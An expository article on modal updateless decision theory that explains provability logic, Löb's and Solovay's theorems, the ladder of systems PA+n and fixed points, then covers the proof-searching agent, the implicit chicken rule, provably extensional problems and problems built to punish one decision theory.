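# Optimality theorems for modal updateless decision theory, and how strong its proof system must be

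## Provability logic and the ladder of stronger proof systems

Modal updateless decision theory (modal UDT) is an idealised agent that picks an action by searching for proofs of the form "if I take this action, I get this outcome". It descends from updateless decision theory, a proposal about how to choose when other parts of the world depend on the agent's reasoning, such as when a predictor has read the agent's source code. According to *A primer on provability logic*, Vladimir Slepnev proposed restating the theory in provability logic, a branch of modal logic in which the box □ stands for "provable". On any decision problem that provably rewards agents only for what they do, modal UDT obtains the best possible outcome if its proof system is strong enough. But no fixed agent of this kind is optimal on all such problems. Both theorems depend on what a system of arithmetic can prove about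 proofs, including its own.

### Arithmetic about its own proofs

Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard first-order axiom system for the natural numbers. Its axioms describe zero, successor, addition and multiplication, and include a scheme of induction. PA has no symbols for proofs, but Kurt Gödel showed how to express claims about them in arithmetic. He gave every formula and every list of formulas a code number, so that "p codes a PA proof of the formula with code x" is a relation between two numbers that a computer can check. The sentence □A abbreviates the arithmetical claim that some number codes a PA proof of A. For example, □(2+2=4) is a true claim about numbers, and PA proves it.

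The symbol ⊥ stands for a fixed falsehood such as 0=1, so □⊥ is the claim that PA is inconsistent, and ¬□⊥ is the claim that it is consistent.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives three facts about □ that M. H. Löb isolated in the 1950s:

1. If PA proves A, then PA proves □A.
2. PA proves □(A→B) → (□A→□B).
3. PA proves □A → □□A.

The list does not include □A→A. By Löb's theorem, PA proves □A→A only when it already proves A. So even though everything PA proves is true, PA does not prove □A→A for every A. Löb was answering a question from Leon Henkin about a sentence B that PA proves equivalent to its own provability, B ↔ □B. Since PA proves □B→B, the theorem implies that PA proves B.

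The proof uses Gödel's diagonal lemma, which supplies, for any property that arithmetic can express, a sentence that PA proves equivalent to its own having that property. Suppose PA proves □A→A. Take a B for which PA proves B ↔ (□B→A), and reason inside PA:

1. From B one gets □B→A. Boxing this with facts 1 and 2 yields □B → (□□B→□A).
2. Fact 3 yields □B→□□B, so □B→□A.
3. The supposition □A→A now yields □B→A. That is equivalent to B, so PA proves B.
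4. By fact 1 PA proves □B, and step 3 then delivers A.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem where A=⊥. The consistency claim ¬□⊥ is the same formula as □⊥→⊥, so if PA proved it, PA would also prove ⊥. Therefore, if PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency.

The limitation applies to every claim of unprovability. A contradiction implies anything, so PA proves □⊥→□A for any A, and hence ¬□A→¬□⊥. Since PA cannot prove ¬□⊥, it never proves ¬□A. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that read each other's code before choosing to cooperate or defect. One of them, DefectBot, defects against everyone. PA easily proves that it does, but does not prove that "DefectBot cooperates" lacks a PA proof. An agent that acts on the results of proof searches immediately faces this limitation,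 because PA cannot prove that a search fails.

The same paper has an example in which Löb's theorem helps. FairBot cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. When FairBot plays a copy of itself, mutual cooperation and mutual defection might seem equally consistent with this definition. But the definition gives □(FairBot cooperates) → FairBot cooperates, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that FairBot cooperates. Both copies find this proof and cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit this result to Slepnev.

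### The logic GL and Solovay's theorem

Gödel-Löb provability logic (GL) keeps the box and drops the rest of arithmetic. Its formulas consist of propositional variables p, q and so on, the symbol ⊥, the usual connectives, and □. Its axioms are all propositional tautologies plus two schemes:

- □(A→B) → (□A→□B), the distribution axiom;
- □(□A→A) → □A, which is Löb's theorem written as a formula.

The two rules are modus ponens, which gives B from A and A→B, and necessitation, which gives □A when A is a theorem. Necessitation does not apply to every true formula. For example, ¬□⊥ is true, but □¬□⊥ is false. Löb's third fact, □A→□□A, is not needed as an axiom because it can be derived from the other axioms and the rules.

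Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that GL proves a modal formula if and only if PA proves every sentence obtained by replacing the formula's variables with arithmetical sentences and reading □ as provability in PA. The direction from GL to PA is routine, because GL's axioms and rules translate into Löb's facts and his theorem. The converse requires an arithmetical counterexample for every formula that GL does not prove. *Provability and interpretability logics with restricted realizations* (Icard and Joosten, 2012) outlines Solovay's construction. A formula that GL does not prove fails at the root of some finite tree of possible worlds. Solovay adds a new root below the tree and defines a function that starts there and checks the numbers in order. If a number codes a proof that the function does not settle at some node y ahead of its current position, the function moves to y. If PA proves only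 truths, the function never leaves the new root. Sentences of the form "the function settles at y" nevertheless reproduce the structure of the tree inside PA, and replacing the variables with disjunctions of these sentences turns the modal formula into a sentence that PA does not prove.

An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the theorem. GL does not prove □p ∨ □¬p, so there is an arithmetical sentence S such that PA does not prove "PA proves S or PA proves ¬S". In particular, PA neither proves nor refutes S.

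In symbols, PA does not prove □s ∨ □¬s for that sentence s. If PA proved s or ¬s, it would also prove this disjunction, so it proves neither.

Solovay's theorem replaces part of an undecidable theory with a logic that a computer can decide. A closed formula, one without propositional variables, translates into a single arithmetical sentence, so GL proves the formula exactly when PA proves that sentence. According to the encyclopedia, Dick de Jongh and others showed that GL fits not just PA but any theory with a modest amount of induction and exponentiation, so long as the theory proves no false claim that a number with some checkable property exists. Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, checked both of Gödel's theorems and Solovay's theorem in the proof assistant Lean 4, and they know of no earlier machine-checked proof of Solovay's.

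### Stronger systems, written with the same box

PA does not prove its own consistency, but one can add that consistency as an axiom. The result is a stronger system, and GL can describe it without a new symbol. The deduction theorem of first-order logic provides the means: PA with an extra axiom φ proves ψ exactly when PA alone proves φ→ψ. So if φ and ψ are modal formulas, the modal formula for "PA+φ proves ψ" is

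□(φ→ψ).

For several extra axioms, φ is their conjunction. The box itself always means provability in PA.

PA+0 is PA, and each PA+(n+1) is PA+n plus the axiom that PA+n is consistent. PA+1 is therefore PA plus ¬□⊥. The next step takes two lines:

- "PA+1 is consistent" is ¬□(¬□⊥→⊥), and since ¬□⊥→⊥ is equivalent to □⊥, this is ¬□□⊥.
- PA proves □⊥→□□⊥, so ¬□□⊥ implies ¬□⊥, and PA+2 is simply PA plus ¬□□⊥.

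The same reasoning shows that PA+n is PA plus ¬□ⁿ⊥, where □ⁿ stands for n boxes in a row. "PA+n proves ψ" becomes □(¬□ⁿ⊥→ψ).

All these added axioms are true, given that PA proves only true sentences. PA does not prove ⊥, so □⊥ is false. PA therefore does not prove □⊥ either, so □□⊥ is false, and the same argument works at every level. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem also applies at each level, so each system is strictly stronger than the one below it.

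Moving one step up, from PA to PA+1, can change what an agent does. PA+1 proves that PA has no proof of "DefectBot cooperates". Barasz and colleagues use this in PrudentBot, which cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot. In modal form, the PA+1 condition is □(¬□⊥ → the opponent defects against DefectBot). If this condition used PA instead, PrudentBot would no longer cooperate with its own copy.

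### Evaluating closed formulas by rank

Possible-worlds models reduce questions about closed formulas to short calculations. In such a model, □A is true at a world if A is true at every world accessible from it. GL requires accessibility to be transitive and to have no infinite chain of steps. In a finite model, the rank of a world is the length of the longest chain starting from it, so a world that can access no worlds has rank 0.

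Icard and Joosten cite George Boolos's textbook *The Logic of Provability* for the key fact: whether a closed formula is true at a world depends only on the world's rank. The reason is that a world of rank k has access to worlds of every lower rank and to no others. A single line of worlds 0, 1, 2, ..., each with access to all those below it, can therefore stand in for every model. The rules are brief:

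- ⊥ is false at every rank, and the connectives work rank by rank.
- □ψ holds at rank k if ψ holds at every rank lower than k. At rank 0 there is nothing lower, so every boxed formula holds there.

PA proves a closed formula ψ exactly when ψ holds at every rank. The formula ¬□ⁿ⊥ holds at exactly the ranks n and above, so PA+n proves ψ exactly when ψ holds at all of those ranks.

| Formula | Rank 0 | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 and up | First system to decide it |
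|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⊥ | false | false | false | false | PA refutes it |
| □⊥ | true | false | false | false | PA+1 refutes it |
| ¬□⊥ | false | true | true | true | PA+1 proves it |
| □¬□⊥ | true | false | false | false | PA+1 refutes it |
| □□⊥ | true | true | false | false | PA+2 refutes it |

The rows for □⊥ and □¬□⊥ agree at every rank, so PA proves that the two formulas are equivalent. This equivalence is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, formalized in PA. It means that PA proves its own consistency if and only if PA is inconsistent.

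The formula □⊥ can hold at rank 0 even though PA is consistent, because the low ranks do not describe the ordinary numbers. PA does not prove ¬□⊥, so PA plus □⊥ is a consistent theory and has a model. In that model, some extra element beyond all the ordinary numbers satisfies the arithmetical formula for coding a proof of ⊥. Rank 0 corresponds to models of this sort. Rank n corresponds to models of PA+n that contain a similarly spurious proof that PA+n is inconsistent, and the formula ¬□ⁿ⊥ ∧ □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ holds only at rank n.

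A closed formula is true of the ordinary natural numbers if and only if it holds at all sufficiently high ranks. This follows from a lemma about modal depth, the largest number of boxes nested inside one another in a formula.

### Why enough strength settles every closed formula

By the lemma, a closed formula of modal depth d has the same truth value at every rank from d on. The proof is by induction on the structure of the formula.

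- A formula without boxes combines ⊥ with connectives, so it has the same value at every rank.
- If a formula joins parts by connectives, each part is constant from its own depth on. The depth of the whole is the largest of these, and from there on every part is constant, so the whole is too.
- Take □ψ, where ψ has depth d, so that □ψ has depth d+1. At any rank k ≥ d+1, □ψ holds if ψ holds at ranks 0 to k−1. That range includes ranks 0 to d, and any rank in it above d has the same value for ψ as rank d. So the test at every such k comes down to whether ψ holds at ranks 0 to d, and the answer does not vary with k.

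If the constant value is "true", the formula holds at every rank from d up, so PA+d proves it, and if the value is "false", PA+d proves the negation. Since PA+d proves only true statements, the value at high ranks is also the formula's truth value in the ordinary numbers, which justifies the reading above.

The bound d is the best possible in general. The formula □ᵈ⊥ has depth d, holds at rank d−1 and fails at rank d, so PA+(d−1) neither proves nor refutes it. A weaker system is enough for some formulas. For example, □¬□⊥ has depth 2, but PA+1 already refutes it.

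This analysis of closed formulas is due to Boolos. *On the share of closed IL formulas which are also in GL* (2013) gives an equivalent normal form as a well-known property of GL, namely that every formula without variables is equivalent to a Boolean combination of ⊥, □⊥, □□⊥ and so on. This follows from the lemma, because a closed formula holds either at finitely many ranks or at all but finitely many. For each rank, a formula of the form ¬□ⁿ⊥ ∧ □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ holds only there, so a finite disjunction of such formulas, or the negation of such a disjunction, holds at exactly the same ranks as the closed formula.

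The lemma's guarantee holds only for agents and surroundings described in the modal language, not for arithmetic in general. Barasz and colleagues point out that one can easily write programs whose behaviour no PA+n decides. Their example is a program whose behaviour depends on whether PA+ω, the system that collects the axioms of all the PA+n, is consistent. No closed formula of GL expresses that consistency claim.

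### Fixed points

When an agent reasons about an environment that depends on the agent, the definitions of agent and environment are circular. GL handles such definitions with the modal fixed point theorem, which de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin proved independently in 1975. Let A(p) be a formula in which p occurs only inside boxes. Then there is a formula B, containing only variables of A(p) other than p, such that GL proves B ↔ A(B). This solution is unique up to provable equivalence, meaning that if GL also proves C ↔ A(C), then GL proves B ↔ C.

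Gödel's self-referential sentence p is equivalent to its own unprovability: p ↔ ¬□p. The ranks determine its truth values. At rank 0 every boxed formula holds, so □p is true and p is false. At every higher rank, □p is false because p fails at rank 0, so p is true. These values match the row for ¬□⊥ in the table, so the fixed point is ¬□⊥. Gödel's sentence is therefore equivalent to the consistency of PA, which can be stated without self-reference.

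The calculation also suggests why the solution is unique. When every occurrence of p is inside a box, the values at lower ranks determine the value of p at each rank. Without this condition the theorem fails, because p ↔ ¬p has no solution and every formula solves p ↔ p.

The theorem extends to several formulas that refer to one another, as long as the variables being solved for occur only inside boxes. *A primer on provability logic* adds that uniqueness holds even among solutions in the full language of arithmetic. Two programs with the same modal descriptions therefore behave alike, even if their code differs.

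As an example with two formulas, let FairBot meet a contrarian program that cooperates exactly when PA does not prove that FairBot cooperates. Write f for "FairBot cooperates" and c for "the contrarian cooperates":

f ↔ □c, c ↔ ¬□f.

| | Rank 0 | Rank 1 | Rank 2 and up | Closed formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | true | false | false | □⊥ |
| c | false | false | true | ¬□□⊥ |

At the high ranks, which give the actual outcome, FairBot defects and the contrarian cooperates. FairBot finds no proof of c, although c is true, because the weakest system on the ladder that proves c is PA+2. Letting FairBot search in PA+2 does not help. The definition of f becomes f ↔ □(¬□□⊥→c), and the new solution for c is ¬□□□□⊥, which requires PA+4 to prove. In general, if FairBot searches in PA+n, the proof it needs first appears in PA+(n+2).

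## How modal UDT chooses, and what counts as a fair problem

Modal UDT grew out of a setup with two computer programs. A universe program U() computes a payoff, and in doing so calls an agent program A(). The agent has the source code of both programs, but it cannot run U() to find the payoff, because U() would call A(), which would run U() again, and so on forever. Instead, it can prove things about U().

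Newcomb's problem can be written in a few lines in this style. A predictor offers the agent two boxes. The first holds 1,000. The second holds 1,000,000 if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Slepnev's version, in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), is a universe program that calls A() once to fill the boxes and again to pay out. Action 1 is taking only the second box, and action 2 is taking both. Both calls return the same answer, so action 1 pays 1,000,000 and action 2 pays 1,000.

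### Slepnev's agent with a halting oracle

A halting oracle is an imaginary device that says, for any program, whether it ever stops. Slepnev's agent uses the oracle for one purpose, to learn whether a formal system S, such as PA, proves a given sentence. It then works in three steps:

1. If S proves that the agent does not take some action a, take a immediately.
2. Otherwise, for every action a, look for a payoff u such that S proves "if A() = a, then U() = u". If some action has no such proof, give up.
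3. Take the action with the highest payoff found in step 2.

Step 1 is the chicken rule, or "playing chicken with the universe". Without it, the agent can wrongly reject a good action. An implication is true whenever its first half is false, so if S proves that the agent does not take action 1, S also proves "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0", and the same for any other payoff. Implications proved this way are called spurious counterfactuals. An agent that believes one may avoid the action because of it, which makes the first half of the implication false.

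*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) explains how this happens in a universe that pays 5 for one action and 10 for the other. Suppose an agent has no chicken rule, and for each action it tests possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one it can prove. It tests 5 first for the 5-action and 0 first for the 10-action. Because the 10-action pays 10, PA proves "if I take the 10-action, I get 0" only if PA proves that the agent does not take it. The agent therefore takes the 5-action exactly when PA proves that it takes the 5-action. By Löb's theorem, PA does prove this, so the agent gets only 5.

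The chicken rule blocks the argument at its start. If S proved that the agent does not take a, the agent would take a, and S would have proved something false. So as long as S proves only truths, it never proves that the agent avoids any particular action. In Newcomb's problem, S proves the two correct payoffs from the source code of U() alone. It cannot also prove that action 1 pays, say, 42, because the two claims together would imply that the agent does not take action 1. The agent finds 1,000,000 for action 1 and 1,000 for action 2, and takes one box. (This argument assumes from outside that S is sound. S cannot prove for itself that the wrong payoffs have no proofs, as Slepnev confirmed to a commenter.)

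Slepnev credited the basic idea to Vladimir Nesov and himself, and Nesov wrote in the comments that he had worked out the chicken rule some months before. An earlier version of the agent searched for proofs up to a maximum length, which made its behaviour depend on an arbitrary number in its code. The version with the oracle has no such number, and Slepnev could say that it is optimal in the sense that it takes whichever action S proves to be best. This optimality is relative to S, so it gives no guarantee in a universe where S cannot prove what the actions lead to.

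### The move to provability logic

Slepnev later rebuilt the agent in provability logic, writing as cousin_it (2017), in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*. (Readers were commenting on the post as early as 2014.) The simplest case has one yes-or-no action A and one desired outcome O. The agent acts if PA proves that acting implies the outcome:

A ↔ □(A→O).

The outcome may itself depend on A, and the fixed point theorem then solves for both. Slepnev's four small examples come out as follows.

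| Outcome O | Solution for A | What really happens |
|---|---|---|
| ⊤ (always occurs) | ⊤ | The agent acts, and O occurs |
| ⊥ (never occurs) | □⊥ | The agent does not act, and O does not occur |
| A (occurs if the agent acts) | ⊤ | The agent acts, and O occurs |
| ¬A (occurs if the agent does not act) | □⊥ | The agent does not act, and O occurs |

The agent gets the outcome in every case where it is possible. In the last row, A ↔ □(A→¬A) simplifies to A ↔ □¬A, so A is true at rank 0 and false at every higher rank, like □⊥.

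With more actions and outcomes, the agent collects every provable sentence of the form "if this action, then this outcome" and takes the action paired with the outcome it ranks highest. Benja Fallenstein, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied in the comments that the modal setting also allows exact definitions of a "decision theory" and a "decision problem", and sketched both.

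### Universes, agents, problems and theories

All four of Fallenstein's definitions use lists of modal formulas, and GL proves that exactly one formula in each list is true. Outcomes are numbered from best to worst, starting with 1. If the agent is indifferent between several outcomes, they share a number, and the formula for that number is the disjunction of their formulas.

A **modal universe** is a list U₁, ..., Uₙ of closed formulas, where Uⱼ means "outcome j occurs". An example is U₁ = ¬□⊥ and U₂ = □⊥. In this universe the best outcome occurs if PA is consistent, so it does occur, although PA cannot prove that it does.

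A **modal agent** is a list A₁, ..., Aₘ of closed formulas, where Aᵢ means "the agent takes action i". The agent (⊤, ⊥) takes action 1, and PA proves that it does. The agent (□⊥, ¬□⊥) takes action 2, since PA is consistent, but only PA+1 and stronger systems prove this.

A **modal decision problem** is a universe with a slot for an agent: a list of formulas P₁, ..., Pₙ in the variables a₁, ..., aₘ, which stand for the agent's actions. The plainest interesting problem with two actions gives the best outcome to action 2:

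P₁ = a₂, P₂ = ¬a₂.

Putting the agent (□⊥, ¬□⊥) in the slot gives U₁ = ¬□⊥ and U₂ = □⊥, the universe described above. In this notation, Slepnev's Newcomb program reverses which action leads to which outcome, with P₁ = a₁ and P₂ = ¬a₁, where outcome 1 is 1,000,000 and outcome 2 is 1,000.

A **modal decision theory** is an agent that takes a universe as input. It is a list of formulas T₁, ..., Tₘ in the variables u₁, ..., uₙ, which stand for the outcomes. The formulas must also be fully modalized, meaning that every variable is inside a box. For example, T₂ = □u₁ and T₁ = ¬□u₁ describe a theory that takes action 2 if PA proves that the best outcome occurs, and action 1 otherwise.

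The extra condition reflects how the two programs differ. The universe can run the agent and react to what it does, so a problem may use a₂ directly. The agent can only search for proofs about the universe, so a theory may use □u₁ but not u₁ by itself.

Without the condition, some pairings of a decision theory with a problem have no definite answer. An example is the theory T₁ = u₁, T₂ = ¬u₁, which the condition forbids. On the plain problem, this theory would have to take action 2 exactly when it does not take action 2, and on the mirror-image problem, either action would fit the definitions.

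With the condition in place, a problem's formulas may leave their variables outside boxes without causing such trouble. To run theory T on problem P, substitute the formulas P₁, ..., Pₙ for the variables u₁, ..., uₙ in T. Each uⱼ was inside a box, so everything substituted for it is inside a box too, including every aᵢ. The resulting equations,

Aᵢ ↔ Tᵢ(P₁(A), ..., Pₙ(A)) for each action i,

therefore meet the requirement of the fixed point theorem, for which Boolos (2010), in *The fixed point theorem*, uses the term "modalized in p". Putting the solution A₁, ..., Aₘ into P gives the outcomes U₁, ..., Uₙ. Since the solution is unique up to provable equivalence, every theory takes one definite action on every problem and gets one definite outcome. The example theory T₂ = □u₁ gives A₂ ↔ □A₂ on the plain problem. By Löb's theorem the solution is A₂ = ⊤, and the theory gets the best outcome.

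### The algorithm

Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, published the proof-searching agent in a form that tries the outcomes from best to worst. Modal UDT follows the same steps:

1. Go through the outcomes j = 1, 2, ..., n, starting with the best.
2. For each outcome, go through the actions i = 1, 2, ..., m.
3. If PA proves "if I take action i, I get outcome j", take action i and stop.
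4. If no pair has a proof, take action 1.

Since the outer loop runs over outcomes, the agent tests every action for the best outcome before it considers the second-best. If several actions pass the test for the same outcome, the agent takes the lowest-numbered one. Action 1 in the last line is an arbitrary default, which the agent takes when no action passes for any outcome.

In modal terms, step 3 tests whether □(Aᵢ→Uⱼ) holds. The formula for action i is true if some pair (j, i) passes this test and no earlier pair does. The formula for action 1 is also true if no pair passes. Either there is a first pair that passes or there is none, so GL proves that exactly one of the formulas is true. The agent's own actions appear in the formulas only inside boxes, so the fixed point theorem can eliminate them. The resulting formulas contain only the outcome variables, as the definition of a decision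 theory requires.

To search for proofs in a stronger system, PA+n, the agent tests □(¬□ⁿ⊥ → (Aᵢ→Uⱼ)) instead. This version is called UDT(PA+n), and UDT(PA+0) is the version above.

Running this agent requires a halting oracle. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they intend the algorithm as a definition of choosing well, not as something to run. Even without an oracle, we can work out what the agent does on a given modal problem, because the calculation by ranks takes finitely many steps.

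On the plain problem, U₁ is A₂ and U₂ is A₁, because exactly one action is taken. The first two tests are enough:

| | Rank 0 | Rank 1 and up |
|---|---|---|
| □(A₁→U₁): does action 1 give outcome 1? | true | false |
| □(A₂→U₁): does action 2 give outcome 1? | true | true |
| Action taken | 1 | 2 |
| Outcome obtained | 2 | 1 |

At rank 0 every boxed formula holds, so the first test succeeds and the agent takes action 1. It gets the worse outcome there, so A₁→U₁ is false at rank 0, and the first test therefore fails from rank 1 on. The second test checks A₂→A₂, which is true at every rank, so the agent then takes action 2. The agent's real behaviour is its behaviour at high ranks, so modal UDT takes action 2 and obtains the best outcome.

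The solution is A₁ = □⊥ and A₂ = ¬□⊥, the second of the two example agents above. PA proves that action 2 leads to the best outcome, which is all the agent needs, but PA does not prove that the agent takes action 2.

### Playing chicken without a rule for it

Modal UDT has no explicit chicken rule, the step that checks whether PA proves "I do not take action i". When Fallenstein praised the modal version, cousin_it replied that the rule had disappeared and he no longer remembered why it had been necessary. Abram Demski pointed out that the rule is still there implicitly.

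Suppose PA proves that the agent does not take action i. Then PA also proves that if the agent takes action i, it gets outcome 1, because a conditional with a false premise is true. The search must therefore stop while testing outcome 1, either at action i or at a lower-numbered action. If it stops at i, the agent takes an action that PA proves it does not take, which is impossible because PA proves only truths. If it stops at a lower-numbered action, PA has proved that this action leads to outcome 1, so the agent takes it and gets outcome 1. Soares and Fallenstein give essentially this argument. Spurious proofs can therefore exist, but only when the agent gets the best outcome anyway.

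Spurious proofs do exist in Newcomb's problem. There U₁ is A₁, so the first test is whether A₁→A₁ is provable, and it succeeds at every rank. PA proves that the agent takes action 1, hence that it does not take action 2, hence that action 2 would also have paid 1,000,000. This last proof is spurious, but it does not affect the choice because the agent has already stopped searching. An explicit chicken rule would have prevented PA from proving that the agent avoids action 2. *Third-person counterfactuals* examines what follows from leaving that rule out, so it has to treat this situation as a separate case when it shows that modal UDT does well.

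A prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy makes the implicit rule visible. In Soares and Fallenstein's example, the agent gets 3 if it defects while the copy cooperates, 2 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, and 0 if it cooperates while the copy defects. Since the copy always does the same thing, only 2 and 1 can occur. But the agent still tests the payoff 3 first. No action really leads to 3, so the test "does cooperating give 3?" amounts to "does PA prove that I do not cooperate?", and likewise for defecting. These are exactly the questions that the chicken rule asks. The ranks show the effect:

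| | Rank 0 | Rank 1 | Rank 2 and up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does cooperating give 3? | true | false | false |
| Does defecting give 3? | true | true | false |
| Does cooperating give 2? | true | true | true |
| Action taken | cooperate | defect | cooperate |

The agent really cooperates, although it defects at rank 1, where PA appears to prove that it does not defect. Since each action occurs at some rank, PA does not prove, for either action, that the agent avoids it, so no spurious proof is possible. The agent only needed a proof that cooperating yields 2. Such a proof uses the copy wherever it occurs in the universe program, so the agent never had to recognise its opponent as a copy.

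Benson-Tilsen shows that this kind of search is hard to avoid for an agent that records the first provable payoff for each action. If the agent knows only the possible actions and payoffs, it can guarantee itself the best available payoff only by testing the highest possible payoff first for every action. Benson-Tilsen still finds the strategy unattractive, because the agent seems to undermine its own self-knowledge and it is unclear whether an agent that could edit its code would keep the chicken clause.

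The protection also depends on the agent reasoning about itself. Soares and Fallenstein apply the same search to an agent that always picks the lowest of three actions. PA proves that this agent takes neither of the other two, so it also proves, vacuously, that taking either one leads to the best outcome. The search then recommends the middle action if it tests that one first. Nothing prevents this, because the agent under study does not act on the recommendation. Even when modal UDT reasons about itself, it can be misled if payoffs depend on what is provable, because it judges an action by ranks at which it takes the action for strange reasons, as at rank 1 above.

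### Fair problems

No agent can do well on every problem if problems may reward or punish an agent for its source code. For example, a universe could reward every program except modal UDT. A theorem about optimal choice must therefore cover only problems where an agent's outcome depends only on its actions.

The early definitions combined two requirements. For cousin_it, a fair problem is one in which every action logically implies some outcome and the agent can prove the implication. Benson-Tilsen separates the requirements. A universe is "behavioral" if any two agents that take the same action get the same payoff, and "transparent" if PA can prove which payoff follows from the agent's action. Unsurprisingly, a proof-searching agent succeeds on problems with both properties. Fallenstein's definition requires only that the problem be behavioral and does not limit how hard the payoffs are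 to prove.

A decision problem is **provably extensional** if GL proves

(a₁↔b₁) ∧ ... ∧ (aₘ↔bₘ) → (Pⱼ(a)↔Pⱼ(b)) for every outcome j.

Here a and b stand for two agents. The formula says that if they take the same action, they get the same outcome.

The condition always holds if the action variables stand outside all boxes. Then P₁, ..., Pₙ are built from the variables and closed formulas using only "and", "or" and "not", so replacing a variable by another with the same truth value cannot change the result. The closed formulas may still contain boxes, for instance in a clause that depends on whether PA is consistent. For the plain problem, the condition requires that a₂↔b₂ implies both a₂↔b₂ and ¬a₂↔¬b₂. GL proves both implications because they are tautologies.

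GL does not prove the condition for every problem. Take a problem that gives the best outcome if PA proves that the agent takes action 1:

P₁ = □a₁, P₂ = ¬□a₁.

The agents (⊤, ⊥) and (¬□⊥, □⊥) both take action 1. PA proves this of the first agent, which gets the best outcome. For the second agent PA would have to prove its own consistency, so that agent gets outcome 2. If GL proved the fairness condition for this problem, it would prove the special case

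(⊤↔¬□⊥) → (□⊤↔□¬□⊥),

which simplifies to ¬□⊥→□¬□⊥, or "if PA is consistent, PA proves that it is consistent". This is false, and GL proves only truths.

Extensionality requires that agents that take the same action get the same outcome, even if no one can prove that their actions match. Every modal problem has a weaker property that is easy to confuse with this one. If GL proves that two agents take the same action, it also proves that they get the same outcome, because provably equivalent formulas can replace each other even inside boxes.

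A provably extensional problem comes down to a table with one outcome for each action. To find the entry for action 1, put the constant agent (⊤, ⊥) into the problem, and for action 2 use (⊥, ⊤). With only constants in the slots, each Pⱼ becomes a closed formula, and a closed formula is either true or false of the natural numbers. Exactly one of them is true for each action, and its number is the entry. By extensionality, any other agent that takes the same action gets the same outcome. For two actions, one can write this out as

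Pⱼ(a₁, a₂) ↔ (a₁ ∧ Pⱼ(⊤, ⊥)) ∨ (a₂ ∧ Pⱼ(⊥, ⊤)),

which holds whenever exactly one of a₁ and a₂ is true.

The table exists even if PA cannot prove what is in it. Consider the problem

P₁ = (a₂ ∧ ¬□⊥) ∨ (a₁ ∧ □⊥), P₂ = ¬P₁,

which rewards action 2 if PA is consistent and action 1 if it is not. The action variables are outside the boxes, so the problem is provably extensional. Its true table is the same as that of the plain problem: action 2 leads to the best outcome and action 1 to the second-best. But the entry for action 2 depends on ¬□⊥ and the entry for action 1 on the falsity of □⊥, so PA proves neither entry, while PA+1 proves both. Problems built to punish one chosen agent are also provably extensional, and they too have a true table, which the punished agent's own proof system is too weak to establish.

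## Problems built to punish one agent

A problem can reward agents only for what they do and still be designed to punish one particular agent. *Problematic Problems for TDT*, a 2012 LessWrong post by drnickbone, described the idea, with timeless decision theory (TDT) as the target. TDT is Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an agent should choose as if it were fixing the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. It is closely related to updateless decision theory, and agents using either theory take one box in Newcomb's problem. An agent using causal decision theory (CDT), which counts only what an action causes, takes both boxes because their contents are already fixed, and gets $1,000.

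### drnickbone's problems

Discrimination is an openly unfair problem, included for contrast. A predictor called Omega offers the usual two boxes. Box A always holds $1,000. Box B is empty if Omega detects that the agent runs TDT, and holds $1 million otherwise. If a TDT agent and a CDT agent both take both boxes, they receive different amounts, so the payoff depends on the agent's decision theory as well as its action.

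In Problem 1, the contents of box B depend on a simulated agent, and Omega no longer checks the actual one. Omega, which never lies, announces that it has already simulated a TDT agent facing this same problem. It put $1 million in box B if the simulated agent took only that box, and left it empty if the simulated agent took both. Box A holds $1,000 either way.

A TDT agent reasons as it would in Newcomb's problem. The same procedure produces its own choice and the simulated one, so if it took both boxes, box B would be empty. It therefore takes only box B and gets $1 million. The simulated agent also took only box B, so box B is full whoever is playing, and a CDT agent takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. Box A could hold any amount below $1 million, so the CDT agent could get almost twice as much as the TDT agent.

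Several readers denied that Problem 1 is fair. One argued that every agent except a TDT agent knows it is not the simulated one, and that the TDT agent lacks this information only because it runs TDT. Others tried to give the TDT agent this information. Suppose two TDT programs, Alice and Bob, differ only in a comment in their source code, and Omega reveals that it simulated Alice. Alice still has to take one box. Bob can see that its code was not simulated. It predicts that Alice takes one box, so it can safely take both.

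This trick fails if Omega simulates Bob instead, so each variant of TDT still has a problem on which the other variants beat it. It also fails if Omega keeps the code secret and reveals only that the simulated agent ran TDT, because Bob then cannot rule out being the simulation. Another worry was that programs that treat near-copies as strangers might stop cooperating with them in a prisoner's dilemma. The defender of the trick replied that Alice and Bob face mirror-image situations in that game and could still recognise that they will choose alike.

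In another variant from the same discussion, Omega treats the two theories alike by flipping a coin and simulating a CDT agent on heads and a TDT agent on tails. Box B is then full only on tails. The TDT agent takes only box B and averages $500,000, while the CDT agent takes both boxes and averages $501,000. (The commenter who described the case put the CDT agent's average at $500,500, but the stated payoffs give $501,000.) If TDT took both boxes as well, box B would always be empty and both agents would get $1,000.

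Problem 2 has ten boxes, and the agent may take only one. Omega has simulated a TDT agent on the problem many times and put $1 million in the box that the agent is least likely to take. If several boxes tie, Omega uses the one with the lowest number. The TDT agent's best strategy is to pick each box with probability 1/10. All ten boxes then tie, the money goes into box 1, and the agent has a 10% chance of getting it. Any other agent can follow this reasoning and take box 1.

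Nothing in Problem 2 is specific to TDT. A commenter replaced TDT with an arbitrary theory, "XDT", and concluded that there may be no best decision theory.

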